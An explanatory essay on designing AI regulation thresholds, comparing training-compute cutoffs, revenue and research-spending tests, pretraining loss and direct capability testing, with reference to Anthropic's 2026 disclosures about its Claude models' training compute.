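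But computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes that the count includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic said only "most", so the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

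A rule based only on a threshold of 10^26 training operations could therefore miss several of the most capable models on sale. It would also favour developers that train models more efficiently, since two developers could sell equally dangerous models and only the one that used more computing power would have to pay for tests.

Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold since June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposed rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This is some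 evidence against the charge of capture, but only Anthropic can check the efficiency claim, since laboratories usually keep their training figures secret.

In this design, it is mainly the financial test that exempts small firms. At the chip prices above, 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but it would stay exempt until its revenue or research budget grew. Lawmakers could therefore lower the computing threshold further without imposing costs on small developers. They would probably have to, because if the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model equal to one that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years.

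The financial test also has drawbacks. Suppose oversight costs $20 million a year and a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. If the developer had $490 million in revenue, its profit would fall if it grew past the threshold but stayed below $590 million, unless the law phased the duties in. A small company could also release a dangerous open-weight model without any outside test. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models of this kind.

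Regulators could measure ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned of drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a developer could stay under a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

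Testing what the finished model can do would avoid that problem, but someone would have to pay for the tests before knowing whether the law applied. If every developer had to pay, small ones would lose the protection that a computing threshold gives them. A regulator could instead give models below the threshold a short test, free to developers and funded by taxpayers or a levy on the largest developers, and reserve expensive tests for models that did unusually well.
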